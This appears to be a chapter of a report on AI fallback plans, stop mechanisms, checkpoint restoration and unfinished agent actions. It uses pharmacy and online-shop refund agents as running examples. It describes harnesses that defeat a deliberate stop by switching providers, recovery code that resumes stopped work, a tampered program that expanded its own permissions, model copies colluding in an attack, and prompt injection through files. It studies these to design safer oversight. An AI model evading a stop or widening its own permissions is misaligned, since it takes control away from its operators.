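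*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) requires a robot's degraded mode to have an explicit boundary. A robot with a failing sensor should stop doing tasks that need the sensor, because otherwise it will carry on doing them badly. Online services often degrade by switching off features separately, which is difficult to test because ten features that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that instead moves between a few product states, all tested beforehand and ordered by severity.

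### What can take over

The pharmacy has five options, and it can use different ones for different prescriptions.

| Fallback | What it needs beforehand | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model | Tests on this task, adapted instructions, servers to run it | Misses combinations the stronger model would catch, or shares its fault |
| Fixed rules | An up-to-date list of what to approve and what to hold | Holds too much, or misreads a case its authors did not foresee |
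| Human staff | Enough pharmacists, in practice and on call | Too slow for the volume, or out of practice |
| Another supplier | A contract, a tested connection, reserved capacity | Goes down at the same time, or has no room |
| Suspending the service | A way to tell patients, and somewhere else to send them | Patients run out of medicine |

Suspension is the simplest and often the best choice for work that can wait. Fixed rules are safest when they can leave work undone. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes a data-centre controller that normally tests its decisions in a simulation. If the simulation is unavailable, the controller holds any action that would increase power use, move computing jobs or change network routes, but may still take other actions. The pharmacy's rules could similarly approve repeat prescriptions for patients whose medicines have not changed, and hold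 the rest for a pharmacist.

Some systems have several fallbacks that are used in order. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes a solar telescope that depends on a remote language model. If the remote model fails, the telescope is designed to fall back to a smaller model on site, then to fixed rules, then to a human observer. The smaller model was still largely a plan, because the field station did not yet have the hardware to test it properly.

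Average performance can make a fallback look better than it is. *SIGMA* (2026) tests a traffic-signal controller that switches to a simpler method whenever its language model fails, and calculates its expected performance as

(1 − *p*)*J*_full + *pJ*_fallback,

where *p* is the probability of failure and each *J* is the performance in that mode. If the full controller scored 100 and the simple one 70, a 1% failure rate would lower the average only to 99.7. But the simulation treats each failure as independent. In a real outage every junction could be running at 70 for the whole day.

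### The "safe fallback" proposal

Under a proposal known as "safe fallback", regulators would require companies that provide widely deployed AI to plan, for each important use, how to take the system offline quickly without seriously damaging the task that depends on it. The argument for requiring these plans is that the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, while the developer and its customers profit from keeping the system online, so neither will prepare enough without being required to.

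The proposal's main example is a model that watches company networks for intruders. Its developer receives credible reports that copies of the model are colluding in an attack. The developer immediately sends all this work to an older model, with instructions rewritten for it, and lowers its monitors' alarm threshold. Customers put human security specialists on call. Everyone has rehearsed these steps. The newer model returns only after the developer has understood and fixed the problem.

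The precedent is the rule that hospitals must have backup power. The proposal notes two differences, which are that operators may trigger an AI fallback deliberately and that it is not obvious what to fall back to. The second is more serious because a ventilator works equally well on generator or grid power, whereas an older AI model does the job worse, perhaps in ways nobody has measured. The comparison is still useful in other ways. Hospitals regularly check that their generators start, store enough fuel to run them for a limited time, and connect them first to the equipment that patients cannot do without.

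Diverting requests to a weaker model is already routine on a small scale. Perez notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that did this for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Diverting every request needs far more computing power. Risvik and colleagues describe capacity for language models as persistently scarce and say companies cannot fix this just by adding hardware. A developer may be able to load the older model onto the servers the newer one was using, but only if those servers are sound.

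The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, takes up part of the idea. It lists moving an operation to "a backup system or an earlier version" among the measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring. Perez would go further by requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to sustain a defined minimum of service during an AI-related interruption, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Existing continuity rules do not require them to be able to work without AI. Giving this duty to the service providers seems right, because a model's developer is unlikely to know which prescriptions are urgent.

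### When the fallback is not good enough

A weaker model may share the fault that caused the stop. If the pharmacy stops its agent because of a malicious instruction in a patient's file, an older model reading the same file could follow it too. If the developer suspects its training data, every model trained on those data is suspect. Using another supplier's model helps with some of these faults, but models from different suppliers can still fail together.

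On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, all had outages. Anthropic's and SpaceXAI's began at around 6:30 Pacific time and lasted about three hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT from 7:43 to 8:17. During those 34 minutes, a customer with accounts at all three companies might have had no dependable service.

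Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI blamed a failure at its Memphis data centre, without naming the partners. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* says Anthropic had signed a deal to rent one of SpaceXAI's data centres. It also mentions speculation that displaced Claude and Grok users had overloaded ChatGPT. Whatever the cause, the rental deal gives customers enough reason to ask where a second supplier's computers are.

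Such days appear to be getting more common. Ookla counted the days when US complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot exceeded ten times that service's median, and found 6 in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026 (Advanced Television, *AI risk surface has shifted*, 2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, but it had drawn almost no complaints in early 2025, so some of the rise probably reflects a growing number of users.

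A fallback can also fail by accepting invalid data. During an outage at Amazon's cloud company, AWS, in October 2025, its customer support centre switched to another region as planned. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the centre could bypass its account-data system if it failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data and the centre locked out legitimate customers.

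Organisations name human staff as a fallback more readily than any other, but maintain that fallback the least. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) states that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Its examples come from finance, where a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey published in November 2024 found that about three quarters of UK firms were already using AI. A bank whose AI assistant answers customers can revert to its call centre if it has not cut the call centre's staff. A bank that has replaced its rules for spotting suspicious payments with a trained model, and scrapped the rules, has no fallback when the model is shut down.

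Staff keep a skill by using it. If a pharmacist can check 15 prescriptions an hour, the pharmacy could have people check 300 of the day's 6,000 without the agent, which would take 20 working hours a day. That is expensive, and a manager looking for savings will notice it. The checks are also useful even without a shutdown, because comparing the pharmacists' decisions with the agent's can reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

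Even skilled staff may face more work than they can do. Ten pharmacists working eight hours can check 1,200 prescriptions a day, a fifth of the 6,000 that arrive. If 900 are urgent, they can check all of those, but only if the pharmacy sorts the orders first. If they take orders as they arrive, most insulin prescriptions will wait behind routine repeats. The other 4,800 prescriptions a day accumulate, reaching 14,400 after three days. If the agent then returns and can check 8,000 a day, it will clear the backlog in just over a week, or in four and a half days if the pharmacists keep working alongside it.

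### How a fallback can defeat a stop

Developers often build a harness to switch to another model when the first does not respond. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that if his connection to OpenAI failed, he could switch to Anthropic, then to a model on a private cloud, and finally to a Chinese model. Analysts recommend having several models to keep work going during outages. But if someone has cut off the model to stop what an agent is doing, switching to another model lets the agent continue.

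In the online shop, the night manager sees the refund agent overpaying customers and has the model provider block the agent's account. The harness registers a failed call, which can look the same whether the cause is a deliberate block or a broken cable. It connects to a second provider and sends it the same instructions and customer list, and the overpayments continue.

A fallback plan therefore has to keep the service running without resuming the stopped activity. The shop's customers still need refunds, and a clerk can issue them from the order records. The agent's list, notes and half-finished plan should stay frozen, because any of them may contain the fault. The clerk or program replacing the agent needs a separate account with its own limits.

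The harness can still switch automatically during ordinary outages, provided it does so only after the separate stop mechanism confirms that no stop is in force. An outage that also takes down the stop mechanism will then halt the agent unnecessarily, which is another reason to have a fallback that does not run through the harness.

Whether switching to another model defeats a stop depends on what was stopped. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a customer who moved to another model to summarise contracts was not evading the stop. The shop's harness did evade its stop, because the fault lay in the refunds rather than the model. A provider that cuts off a customer should therefore state, in a form the customer's software can read, whether it is withdrawing a model, suspending an account or having an outage.

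Switching back from the fallback needs the same care as switching to it. The telescope's software stops using its remote model after three failed calls and returns to it after one successful call. This is convenient when the network is unreliable, but after a forced shutdown it would restore the stopped system as soon as the connection worked. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a robot may resume only after the problem is resolved and someone has renewed its authority to act.

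### Overload on return

A service can collapse again when it comes back, because all the waiting users send requests at once. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines a metastable failure as a temporary failure whose effects persist after the original fault has gone. A common kind is the retry storm, in which programs that get no answer resend their requests, and the repeats keep the service too busy to answer.

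Suppose a hosted model can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. It goes down for ten minutes, and 48,000 users' requests go unanswered. Each user's software times out after 30 seconds and tries again. When the service returns, these retries arrive at 1,600 a second and new users add 80, so the queue grows by 1,580 a second. Within two seconds it holds more than 3,000 requests, which is over half a minute's work. Every later request times out before it reaches the front, so the servers spend all their capacity on answers that nobody is waiting for, while the users' software sends new copies.

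Limiting admission breaks this cycle. If the service accepts no more than 1,000 requests into its queue and refuses the rest immediately, each accepted request waits at most ten seconds and every answer is useful. Of the 100 requests answered each second, 80 keep up with new users and 20 reduce the backlog, which clears in 40 minutes. An essential service would also reserve some places for urgent requests, because otherwise an ambulance dispatcher would have the same chance of admission as a student who wants help with an essay.

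The programs sending the requests can help by waiting longer after each failure. A typical rule doubles the maximum delay each time, from 30 seconds to one minute, two minutes and so on, and picks a random delay below the maximum. Once the maximum reaches 16 minutes, the average delay is eight minutes, and the 48,000 programs send about 100 requests a second instead of 1,600. The randomness keeps programs that lost their connections at the same moment from all returning at once. However, some users wait several minutes after the service has recovered.

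A circuit breaker is software on the caller's side that stops sending requests after repeated failures. After a pause, it lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, normal traffic resumes, and if they fail, the pause starts again. Requiring more successful trials makes it less likely that traffic resumes too early. A service that still fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single trial but less than a 0.1% chance of passing ten in a row. Unlike a household breaker, which stays off until a person resets it, this kind resets itself, so it is suited to handling outages but not to enforcing a shutdown.

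The AWS outage shows that restoring service can take much longer than repairing the original fault. At 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, a software defect erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m. Meanwhile, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had been losing its leases on them, which it has to renew every few minutes. It then tried to renew them all, but the attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting incoming work and selectively restarting the managing computers, and the leases were restored an hour and a quarter later.

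That released a backlog of network updates, so new servers took longer to connect. Automatic health checks wrongly marked some working equipment as faulty and took it out of service, until engineers switched off that safeguard at 9:36. They began relaxing the limits at 11:23, and the event ended at 2:20 p.m., about twelve hours after they had repaired the original fault.

Google had a smaller version of this problem on 12 June 2025. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a policy change had triggered a fault in newly added code. Cyber Security News reports that engineers disabled the faulty part with a "red-button" switch within 40 minutes, and that most regions recovered within two hours. The restart prolonged the outage in one large region, where programs restarted without randomised, increasing delays, so they all called the same database at once and overwhelmed it.

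The short-lived keys that halt an unreachable agent carry the same risk as AWS's leases. When the renewal service comes back after a long breakdown, all the agents that lost their keys request new ones at once, so the service needs its own admission limits. It must also check that an agent isn't under a stop order before renewing its key, or it will restart agents that someone deliberately shut down.

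## Checkpoints: choosing the state from which to resume

While a fallback does the essential work, operators must decide which checkpoint, if any, the stopped system should resume from. They need to know first whether a checkpoint is complete, and then whether they can trust it.

### What a checkpoint must hold

Someone who only wants to use a trained model needs little more than its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To continue the training, a run needs three other things:

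- **The optimiser state.** The optimiser is the rule that works out how to change the weights after each batch of examples. Common optimisers keep running averages, for every weight, of the corrections that earlier batches called for. Without these averages, the first steps after a restart can be the wrong size, and the model may get worse before it improves.
- **The position in the data.** Without it, the run starts reading from the beginning, repeats some examples and may never reach others.
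- **The random-number state.** Training programs use random numbers to shuffle the data, among other things. If a restart produces a different shuffle, the saved position is useless. A run that stops 40% of the way through one ordering and continues from the same point in another uses about 24% of the examples twice and another 24% never.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta saves the weights and optimiser state every 100 steps. Meta saves the data position at every step because its researchers want the run to use each batch exactly once.

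The weights are a small part of a checkpoint's size. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 504 GPUs where each checkpoint of a 102-billion-parameter model took up about 1.3 terabytes. The weights alone, at the usual two bytes each, would take up about 0.2 terabytes. Optimiser state presumably accounts for most of the rest.

An agent's model does not change while the agent works, so the checkpoint has to record the work rather than the model. The refund agent from the online shop shows what each part of the checkpoint is for.

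| Missing from the checkpoint | What can happen when the refund agent resumes |
|---|---|
| History of the conversation | It applies the old refund rule, because the manager's correction is gone |
| Memory kept between sessions | It asks customers for receipts they have already sent |
| Files | Its history refers to a list of approved refunds that is missing or out of date |
| Running processes | It waits for a reply from a background program that no longer exists |
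| Pending work | Nobody sends the emails that it had scheduled for the morning |

Agent frameworks often save only part of an agent's state. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), checkpoints in LangGraph and CrewAI, two widely used frameworks, cover the agent's history, memory, progress and pending steps, but not its files or running programs. Suppose an agent repairs a fault in a shop's checkout software and runs the tests, which pass. Its server then fails, and a new one starts with the original files. The restored history records that the tests passed, but the software still contains the fault, so the agent publishes the faulty version.

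One remedy is to save the memory of running programs as well. *DeltaBox* (2026) measures two systems that do this by copying a whole virtual machine, and finds that each save pauses the agent for about a second. Copying only the files is quick, but restoring the agent took 14.2 seconds in the same measurements, nearly all of it spent restarting programs and repeating earlier actions.

Another remedy is to save only when no running program holds anything important. *TenonAgent* (2026) discards and rebuilds an agent's workspace only between actions, and only if the harness holds the history, each action ran as a fresh process that has completely ended, and any files that matter are in designated folders. If the agent has started a background server, the workspace stays as it is. This rule is easy to check, but it excludes agents whose work depends on long-running programs.

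### Parts saved at different moments

A checkpoint can contain every part and still be wrong if the parts were copied at different times. Suppose the shop's backup program copies the payment ledger and, five seconds later, the list of orders. Between the two copies, the refund agent sends the refund for order 90 and marks the order as refunded. The checkpoint shows the order as refunded, but its ledger has no record of the payment. The shop was never in that state, because the harness marks an order only after the payment goes through. A clerk who restored the checkpoint might reasonably conclude that the customer was still owed money.

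A consistent checkpoint never records an effect without its cause. The simplest way to get one is to pause all parts of the program while saving, or to save only between steps. The program should also write each checkpoint to a new location and mark it complete only at the end, so that a stop halfway through a save leaves the previous checkpoint intact.

Training runs face the same problem on a larger scale. At the end of each step, thousands of GPUs exchange their proposed changes to the weights. If one fails during the exchange, only some of the others may have received its contribution, and if they all carried on they would be training slightly different models. In the Meta system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, a leader checks whether every GPU in its group has finished the exchange. If all have, they apply the changes together. Otherwise they discard the changes and retry the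 step.

### Write-ahead logs and crash-only software

After a crash, an agent's memory, its database and the user's screen can each show a different version of what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends treating one log as authoritative and rebuilding everything else from it. The harness only appends to this log. It records each consequential tool call before the tool runs, and each result before the user sees it.

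Databases have used write-ahead logs for decades. The harness logs each request before sending it and logs the result afterward. If the log contains both a payment request and its result, the payment needs no further attention. If it contains neither, the harness never sent the request. If it contains only the request, the payment may or may not have gone through, and someone has to check before sending another. If the harness logged a payment only after making it, a stop between the two steps would leave no record of the attempt.

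The log also has to survive a stop at any point. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests testing this by killing the program before, during and after a tool call, and checking each time that no finished work has been lost.

George Candea and Armando Fox took this idea further in *Crash-Only Software* (2003). They proposed programs that have no separate shutdown procedure. Such a program can be stopped only by crashing it, and it runs its recovery code every time it starts. Ordinary programs run their recovery code only after an accident, so its faults can go unnoticed, just as they can in a rarely used stop mechanism. The drawback is that a crash-only program must keep everything important in durable storage at all times.

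This suits forced shutdowns because it reduces the cleanup needed after a hard stop, *H* in the earlier calculation about grace periods. If *H* is small, an operator has little reason to give a distrusted agent time to wind down. But a program that recovers whenever it starts will also resume work that somebody stopped on purpose. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists a suspected fault of this kind, in which a marker meant for crashes survives a deliberate stop and the next start continues the stopped task. The recovery code should therefore check for a stop order before it reads the log.

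### How often to save

Saving takes time, but so does repeating lost work. Let *δ* be the time one save takes, *T* the time between saves, and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving uses up a fraction *δ*/*T* of the run. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys *T*/2 of work, so failures use up a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The total cost is

*δ*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*),

which is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

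*T* = √(2*δM*).

*SPARe* (2026) credits this formula to Young, who published it in 1974, and to Daly, who refined it in 2006.

Training of Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to Lablup. That is about one interruption every 186 minutes. If a save had taken one minute, the best interval between saves would have been √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work would then have taken up roughly 10% of the run.

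In late 2025, Lablup studied its own cluster, which was much smaller and failed only once every 56.2 hours. A save took about 18 seconds in the main phase of training, so the best interval between saves was 44.9 minutes. The run instead saved every 133.5 minutes and lost 2.2% of its time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval.

The formula assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment. Lablup found that operators sometimes ended a run shortly after a checkpoint and lost only three to six minutes of work, while some unexpected failures erased two to three hours of work. Operators who have to stop a run at once cannot wait for the next save, so they can expect to lose about half a checkpoint interval.

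The formula also leaves out the time a restart takes, which matters more as runs grow. According to *SPARe*, the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. Scaling up the Llama 3 figure gives a failure every 30 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, while Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole run takes up to ten minutes, so at the 18-minute rate only 44% of the time would be spent training, however well the operators chose *T*. To reduce this loss, Meta divides the run into groups and restarts only the group that failed. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay to three minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

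The value of saving an agent's state depends more on what the agent will do next than on how much time has passed. The agent may be able to repeat an hour of reading with little loss, but not a single payment. It therefore makes sense to save just before an action that affects something outside the system, and again just after its result comes back.

### When the newest checkpoint contains the fault

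The newest complete checkpoint preserves the most work, so it is the best choice when a failure is obvious as soon as it happens. But Salpekar and colleagues also describe faults in which a damaged chip produces wrong numbers without any visible error. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions came from numerical problems, including this kind of silent corruption. Engineers traced them to seven machines, sometimes after several days of work. In one case, 32 parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

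Every checkpoint saved between the corruption and its discovery contains the bad numbers. If the system saves every 19 minutes and nobody notices for two days, about 150 checkpoints are bad. A safety stop has the same problem whenever the fault started before the alarm.

Operators can only go back to a checkpoint they have kept. *Safe to Resume?* notes that LangGraph keeps checkpoints without limit by default, while CrewAI lets developers set a maximum. A maximum of 100 would have deleted the last good state in the example. But keeping every checkpoint takes a lot of storage. Storage use on Lablup's cluster grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mainly because of checkpoints. A reasonable compromise is to keep all recent checkpoints and one per day from earlier periods.

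If a fault persists once it has appeared, operators can find the first checkpoint that has it by testing the middle checkpoint, discarding the half that cannot contain the first faulty one, and repeating. Eight tests are enough for 150 checkpoints. This search works only if the test reliably detects the fault, which is doubtful for behaviour that appears only occasionally. It also fails if the fault was there from the start, as it would be if the training data caused it.

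One apparently simpler option is to restore the newest state and let the agent repair the problem itself. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how well this works, using 129 checkpoints saved immediately after an agent had made a mistake in an ordinary task, such as changing the wrong setting on a customer's phone line. Twelve models continued from these checkpoints, with varying amounts of help, in 5,760 runs.

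The best model fully recovered in only 16% of its runs without help, and in 27% when the instructions described the mistake and how to repair it. A full recovery meant correcting the mistake, finishing the task, doing no other damage and, in conversations with a customer, admitting the mistake. Some failures were unavoidable, because the researchers proved that 15 of the checkpoints had no fix. They could demonstrate a fix for only 57, and in 12 of those no model ever corrected the mistake.

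In one group of tests, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, sometimes a duplicate payment. Most of the models were continuing another model's work, which may have made the errors harder to notice. Even so, an operator who knows that a saved state contains a mistake should correct it before the agent resumes, or resume from an earlier state.

### Which saved states are eligible

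*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) turns this into an explicit rule. Suppose an agent is editing a document. Checkpoint A holds a version that has passed its checks. The agent then saves an experimental edit as checkpoint B, which fails a check, and soon afterwards a tool breaks down. Restarting from scratch loses the approved work in A, but restoring the newest checkpoint brings back the failed edit in B.

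The newest stored state is the most recently saved one. The newest eligible state is the most recently saved one that current evidence and policy still support. In the example, these are B and A respectively. Eligibility can change after a state is saved, because an approval may expire or new evidence may show that a check missed something. It therefore has to be decided at restart, and a "good" label from last week is only one piece of evidence.

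An eligible state is not enough by itself. The next action must be permitted too. Document A may still be sound while a payment is unresolved, in which case retrying the payment could send the money twice. The system therefore either grants permission for a particular state together with a particular action, or withholds permission and waits. Zhang and Liu set four requirements:

1. The system distinguishes saved states from eligible ones.
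2. It decides whether to continue, from which state and with what action.
3. It does what it decided, and nothing else.
4. It keeps evidence of the decision and limits the number of attempts.

In 24 test cases, the newest checkpoint was deliberately made ineligible. A program that always restored the newest checkpoint chose wrongly every time, while one that followed the rule chose correctly every time. Both programs restored their chosen state perfectly and ended with work that passed the final check, so inspecting only the finished work would not have revealed the difference.

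That result could also count against the rule, since starting from the wrong state did not harm the final product. But the tasks were short, and the errors were easy to detect and repair. The agents that Dokme and colleagues tested usually failed to repair their errors, so it is risky to assume that an agent will recover from a wrong starting state.

Going back to an older state means repeating work, though much less than starting again. In another set of tests, a program that restarted from the beginning after a failure at the eighth step needed 16 attempts to complete eight steps, while one that restored a checkpoint needed nine.

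Zhang and Liu also tested whether a system would refuse to continue when the evidence supporting the saved state had expired or an outside action was unresolved. The system made the right decision in all 36 runs, granting permission to continue in 12 and withholding it in 24. Zhang and Liu supplied the rules and the facts, so the tests show that software can follow such rules but provide no evidence about writing them, which is harder.

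In the online shop, for example, the refund agent might save a checkpoint after every ten requests, and investigators might find that it began to overpay after reading a malicious message in request 43. The newest checkpoint is the one after request 80, but the newest eligible one under the rule is the one after request 40. The agent can't simply carry on from request 41, because restoring the checkpoint doesn't reverse the payments it has already made, which have to be settled separately.

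### Approvals that a restore cannot rewind

Restoring a checkpoint reverts the agent's records, but it does not undo decisions other people have made since the checkpoint was saved. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look into supplier L. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent might ask for approval again, or pay L as well.

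The harness therefore needs a record that the agent cannot change and that a restore does not alter. Zheng and colleagues prove that this record must contain four kinds of information: the structure of the task and the results it still has to produce, which calls refer to the same real action, which actions are already authorised and how far each has progressed, and which rules apply to a call in progress during the restore. A list of past calls is insufficient because, when the restored agent tries to "approve the purchase", the harness must determine whether this is the purchase the school already approved or a new one.

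A restore is then safe if the harness can allow some set of continuations that meets these conditions:

- No required result disappears, unless it is already complete or whoever required it has agreed to drop it.
- Every step obeys the policy, counting the authorisations given before the restore.
- Every permitted step leaves at least one way to finish the task.
- Every required result that is still possible keeps a way to finish.

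The last condition rules out some plans that look harmless. Suppose a software team must be able to make either a normal release, with approval before deployment, or an emergency release, with deployment first and a report after. Each plan is acceptable alone. But if one workflow must allow both, the harness can neither permit deployment before approval, which would break the normal plan, nor forbid it, which would break the emergency one. The checker that Zheng and colleagues built would reject this workflow and supply a proof. In other cases it returns every safe way to continue.

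The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that every tool call goes through the trusted part of the harness and that someone has described the possible calls and the policy beforehand. An agent that improvises may do things nobody described. The method also doesn't check whether the restored document or plan is any good, so it complements the eligibility rule but cannot replace it.

Restoring an old state can also bring back approvals that someone has since withdrawn. Suppose the shop's manager lets the agent pay refunds of up to £500 on Monday and lowers the limit to £50 on Tuesday. If the checkpoint includes the limit, restoring Monday's state brings back the £500 limit. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents now keep permissions, credentials and commitments along with their memories, and that a stored credential can grant access long after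 the user meant it to lapse. The paper classifies 435 works on such agents and finds that research has concentrated on storing and retrieving this information, with less on governing or recovering it.

The best protection against restoring outdated permissions is to leave them out of the checkpoint. The agent can restore its history and files from Monday's checkpoint, but the payment system should look up today's payment limit. Security fixes and customers' requests to delete their data should also be kept outside the checkpoint, because restoring an old one would otherwise undo them.

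### Copying the evidence before restoring

Restoring an earlier state usually destroys the current one. In the system that Zhang and Liu built, a restore overwrites the working state, deletes all later checkpoints and clears the records of the failure. This is useful after a crash, but after a safety stop it may erase the only evidence of what went wrong. Zhang and Liu keep a log of all attempts where a restore cannot change it, but an investigator will often want the discarded state itself.

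Investigators cannot count on recreating that state by running the system again from the same checkpoint. A language model normally picks each word partly at random. The provider may have updated the model, and a website or database may return something different the second time. Even the arithmetic can vary, because computers round their results and the order of operations affects the rounding. In a common number format, adding 1 to ten thousand trillion and then subtracting ten thousand trillion gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. GPUs split long sums between many circuits, and the order of the additions can change from run to run. A tiny difference in the result can change which word the model picks. The two runs then have different inputs and may diverge further.

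Engineers can remove some of this variation. To find faulty machines, Salpekar and colleagues made training repeatable by feeding in the same data, switching off certain optimisations and forcing the software to use deterministic methods. They suspected any machine whose checkpoint differed from the others. Harnesses can also replay an agent's past by reading outputs and tool results from the log, without calling the model or the tools. If the log is complete, this reproduces what happened, but it cannot show what the agent would have done next.

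A replay without the fault is weak evidence that the fault has gone. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, ten runs in a row will all be clean about 35% of the time.

The safe order is to isolate the agent, copy everything, and only then restore a checkpoint, preferably on a different machine. The copy should include the files, logs, later checkpoints and the memory of running programs, which disappears when the power goes off. Investigators can calculate a digest of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and store the digest separately. The copy will probably contain passwords and customer records, so access to it has to be restricted.

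The copy should also include the rules the stopped system was supposed to follow, taken from a source it could not alter. In one of Zhang and Liu's tests, a tampered program expanded the list of things it was allowed to do and then acted on the new list, so its log agreed with the altered rules. A checker that took the rules from the program accepted the run, but a checker that used its own copy of the rules from before the run started rejected it.

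## Unfinished actions: what was sent before the stop

Restoring a checkpoint recovers an agent's own records but does not cancel the requests it had already sent to other companies, some of which may still take effect. When the night manager killed the online shop's refund agent, it had sent its ninetieth payment request but had not received a reply. Before the agent resumes, somebody has to find out whether the customer received that refund.

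The agent will probably have lost its permission by then too, because a well-designed stop begins by withdrawing credentials. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) studies this combination, in which an agent has sent a refund, received no reply, and is no longer allowed to pay refunds. Whether the old payment went through and whether the shop may send a new one are separate questions.

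### Why the shop's own records cannot settle it

Suppose the ninetieth refund is for £40. At 2:00:00 the harness writes the request in its log and sends it. Two seconds later, the manager kills the harness and revokes its payment key. One of four things has happened by then:

- The request never reached the payment company.
- The payment company refused it.
- The payment company accepted it, and it is waiting in a queue.
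- The payment company paid the customer, but its reply came too late for the harness to record it.

In all four cases the log contains the same line, a request for £40 with no result, so any rule based on the log alone must treat them the same way. Sending the refund again would give £80 in total to a customer who already has the money, while marking the order as refunded would leave a customer whose request never arrived with nothing. Saving more of the agent's state would not help, because the harness had received nothing back that could distinguish the four cases.

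The shop has to get the missing information from the payment company. At 2:05 a clerk searches the company's records for a refund on order 90 and finds none. If the records are up to date, the company has not paid yet. But the first request may still be in the queue. If the clerk sends another refund at 2:06 and the company pays the first one at 2:10, the customer gets both.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, set out two conditions that would make an empty answer conclusive. The payment company would have to guarantee a time limit after which an old request can no longer take effect, and state how long a payment takes to appear in its records. If the limit is ten minutes and the delay is five, an empty answer after 2:15 shows that the £40 will never move. Without such a guarantee, no number of empty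 answers can prove this. The shop could also ask the company to cancel the request and confirm the cancellation.

Revoking the payment key may not stop a queued refund either. Some services check permission only when they accept a request, while others check again when they carry it out. If a service checks only on acceptance, a refund already in the queue when the key is revoked at 2:00 can still pay out at 2:10, and the shop cannot change this from its side.

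The clerk's search needs its own permission. If the stop removed all access to the payment company, nobody could look up order 90 until someone restored access, so Marla and Bhatnagar give the recovery program a separate read-only permission that remains when the right to pay is withdrawn. If the search shows that the customer has the money, the clerk only has to update the order. If it shows that the request can no longer go through, a new refund needs permission that is valid now. An approval from before the stop isn't enough, particularly in this shop, where the manager stopped the agent because its refunds were too high, so the £40 may itself be wrong.

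### Four ways to deal with a missing reply

Programmers have four standard methods for handling a request with no reply, and each depends on something the outside service provides.

| Method | What the shop does | What the payment company must provide | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Sends the request again | Nothing, if a repeat is harmless | The original went through, or still will |
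| Idempotency key | Sends it again with the same fixed label | A record of the labels it has seen, and a guarantee to act only once on each | The company ignores keys, the key has expired, or the repeat carries a new one |
| Compensation | Takes a new action that offsets the old one | A reverse action, such as cancelling a booking | Nothing can offset the effect, or nobody knows whether it happened |
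| Reconciliation | Finds out what happened, then decides | A way to look up old requests, and a time after which the answer is final | The company offers no such search, or its answer can still change |

Retrying an action is safe when doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting a customer's delivery address to 12 Mill Lane twice leaves the same address on file, but issuing a refund twice pays the customer double.

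An idempotency key makes a payment request safer to repeat. The harness chooses a key for the refund, logs it and sends it with the request. If the request arrives again with the same key, the payment company returns the earlier result and moves no money. But payment companies eventually delete these keys. If this one keeps them for 24 hours and the shop spends three days investigating the overpayments, the company will treat the repeated request as a new refund. A forced shutdown is more likely than a brief network fault to last until after the key is deleted.

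Keys also work badly when the request has to change. If the investigators decide that the customer should have received £25, a refund of £25 under the old key conflicts with the stored request for £40. Sending it under a new key may leave the customer with £65. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out a related problem with language models. A model generates its request afresh each time, so the repeat may differ from the original and may not match a key calculated from the original.

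Compensation comes from *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. All-or-nothing database transactions work poorly for long jobs. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, explain that Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a job into small transactions, each with a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then cannot get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

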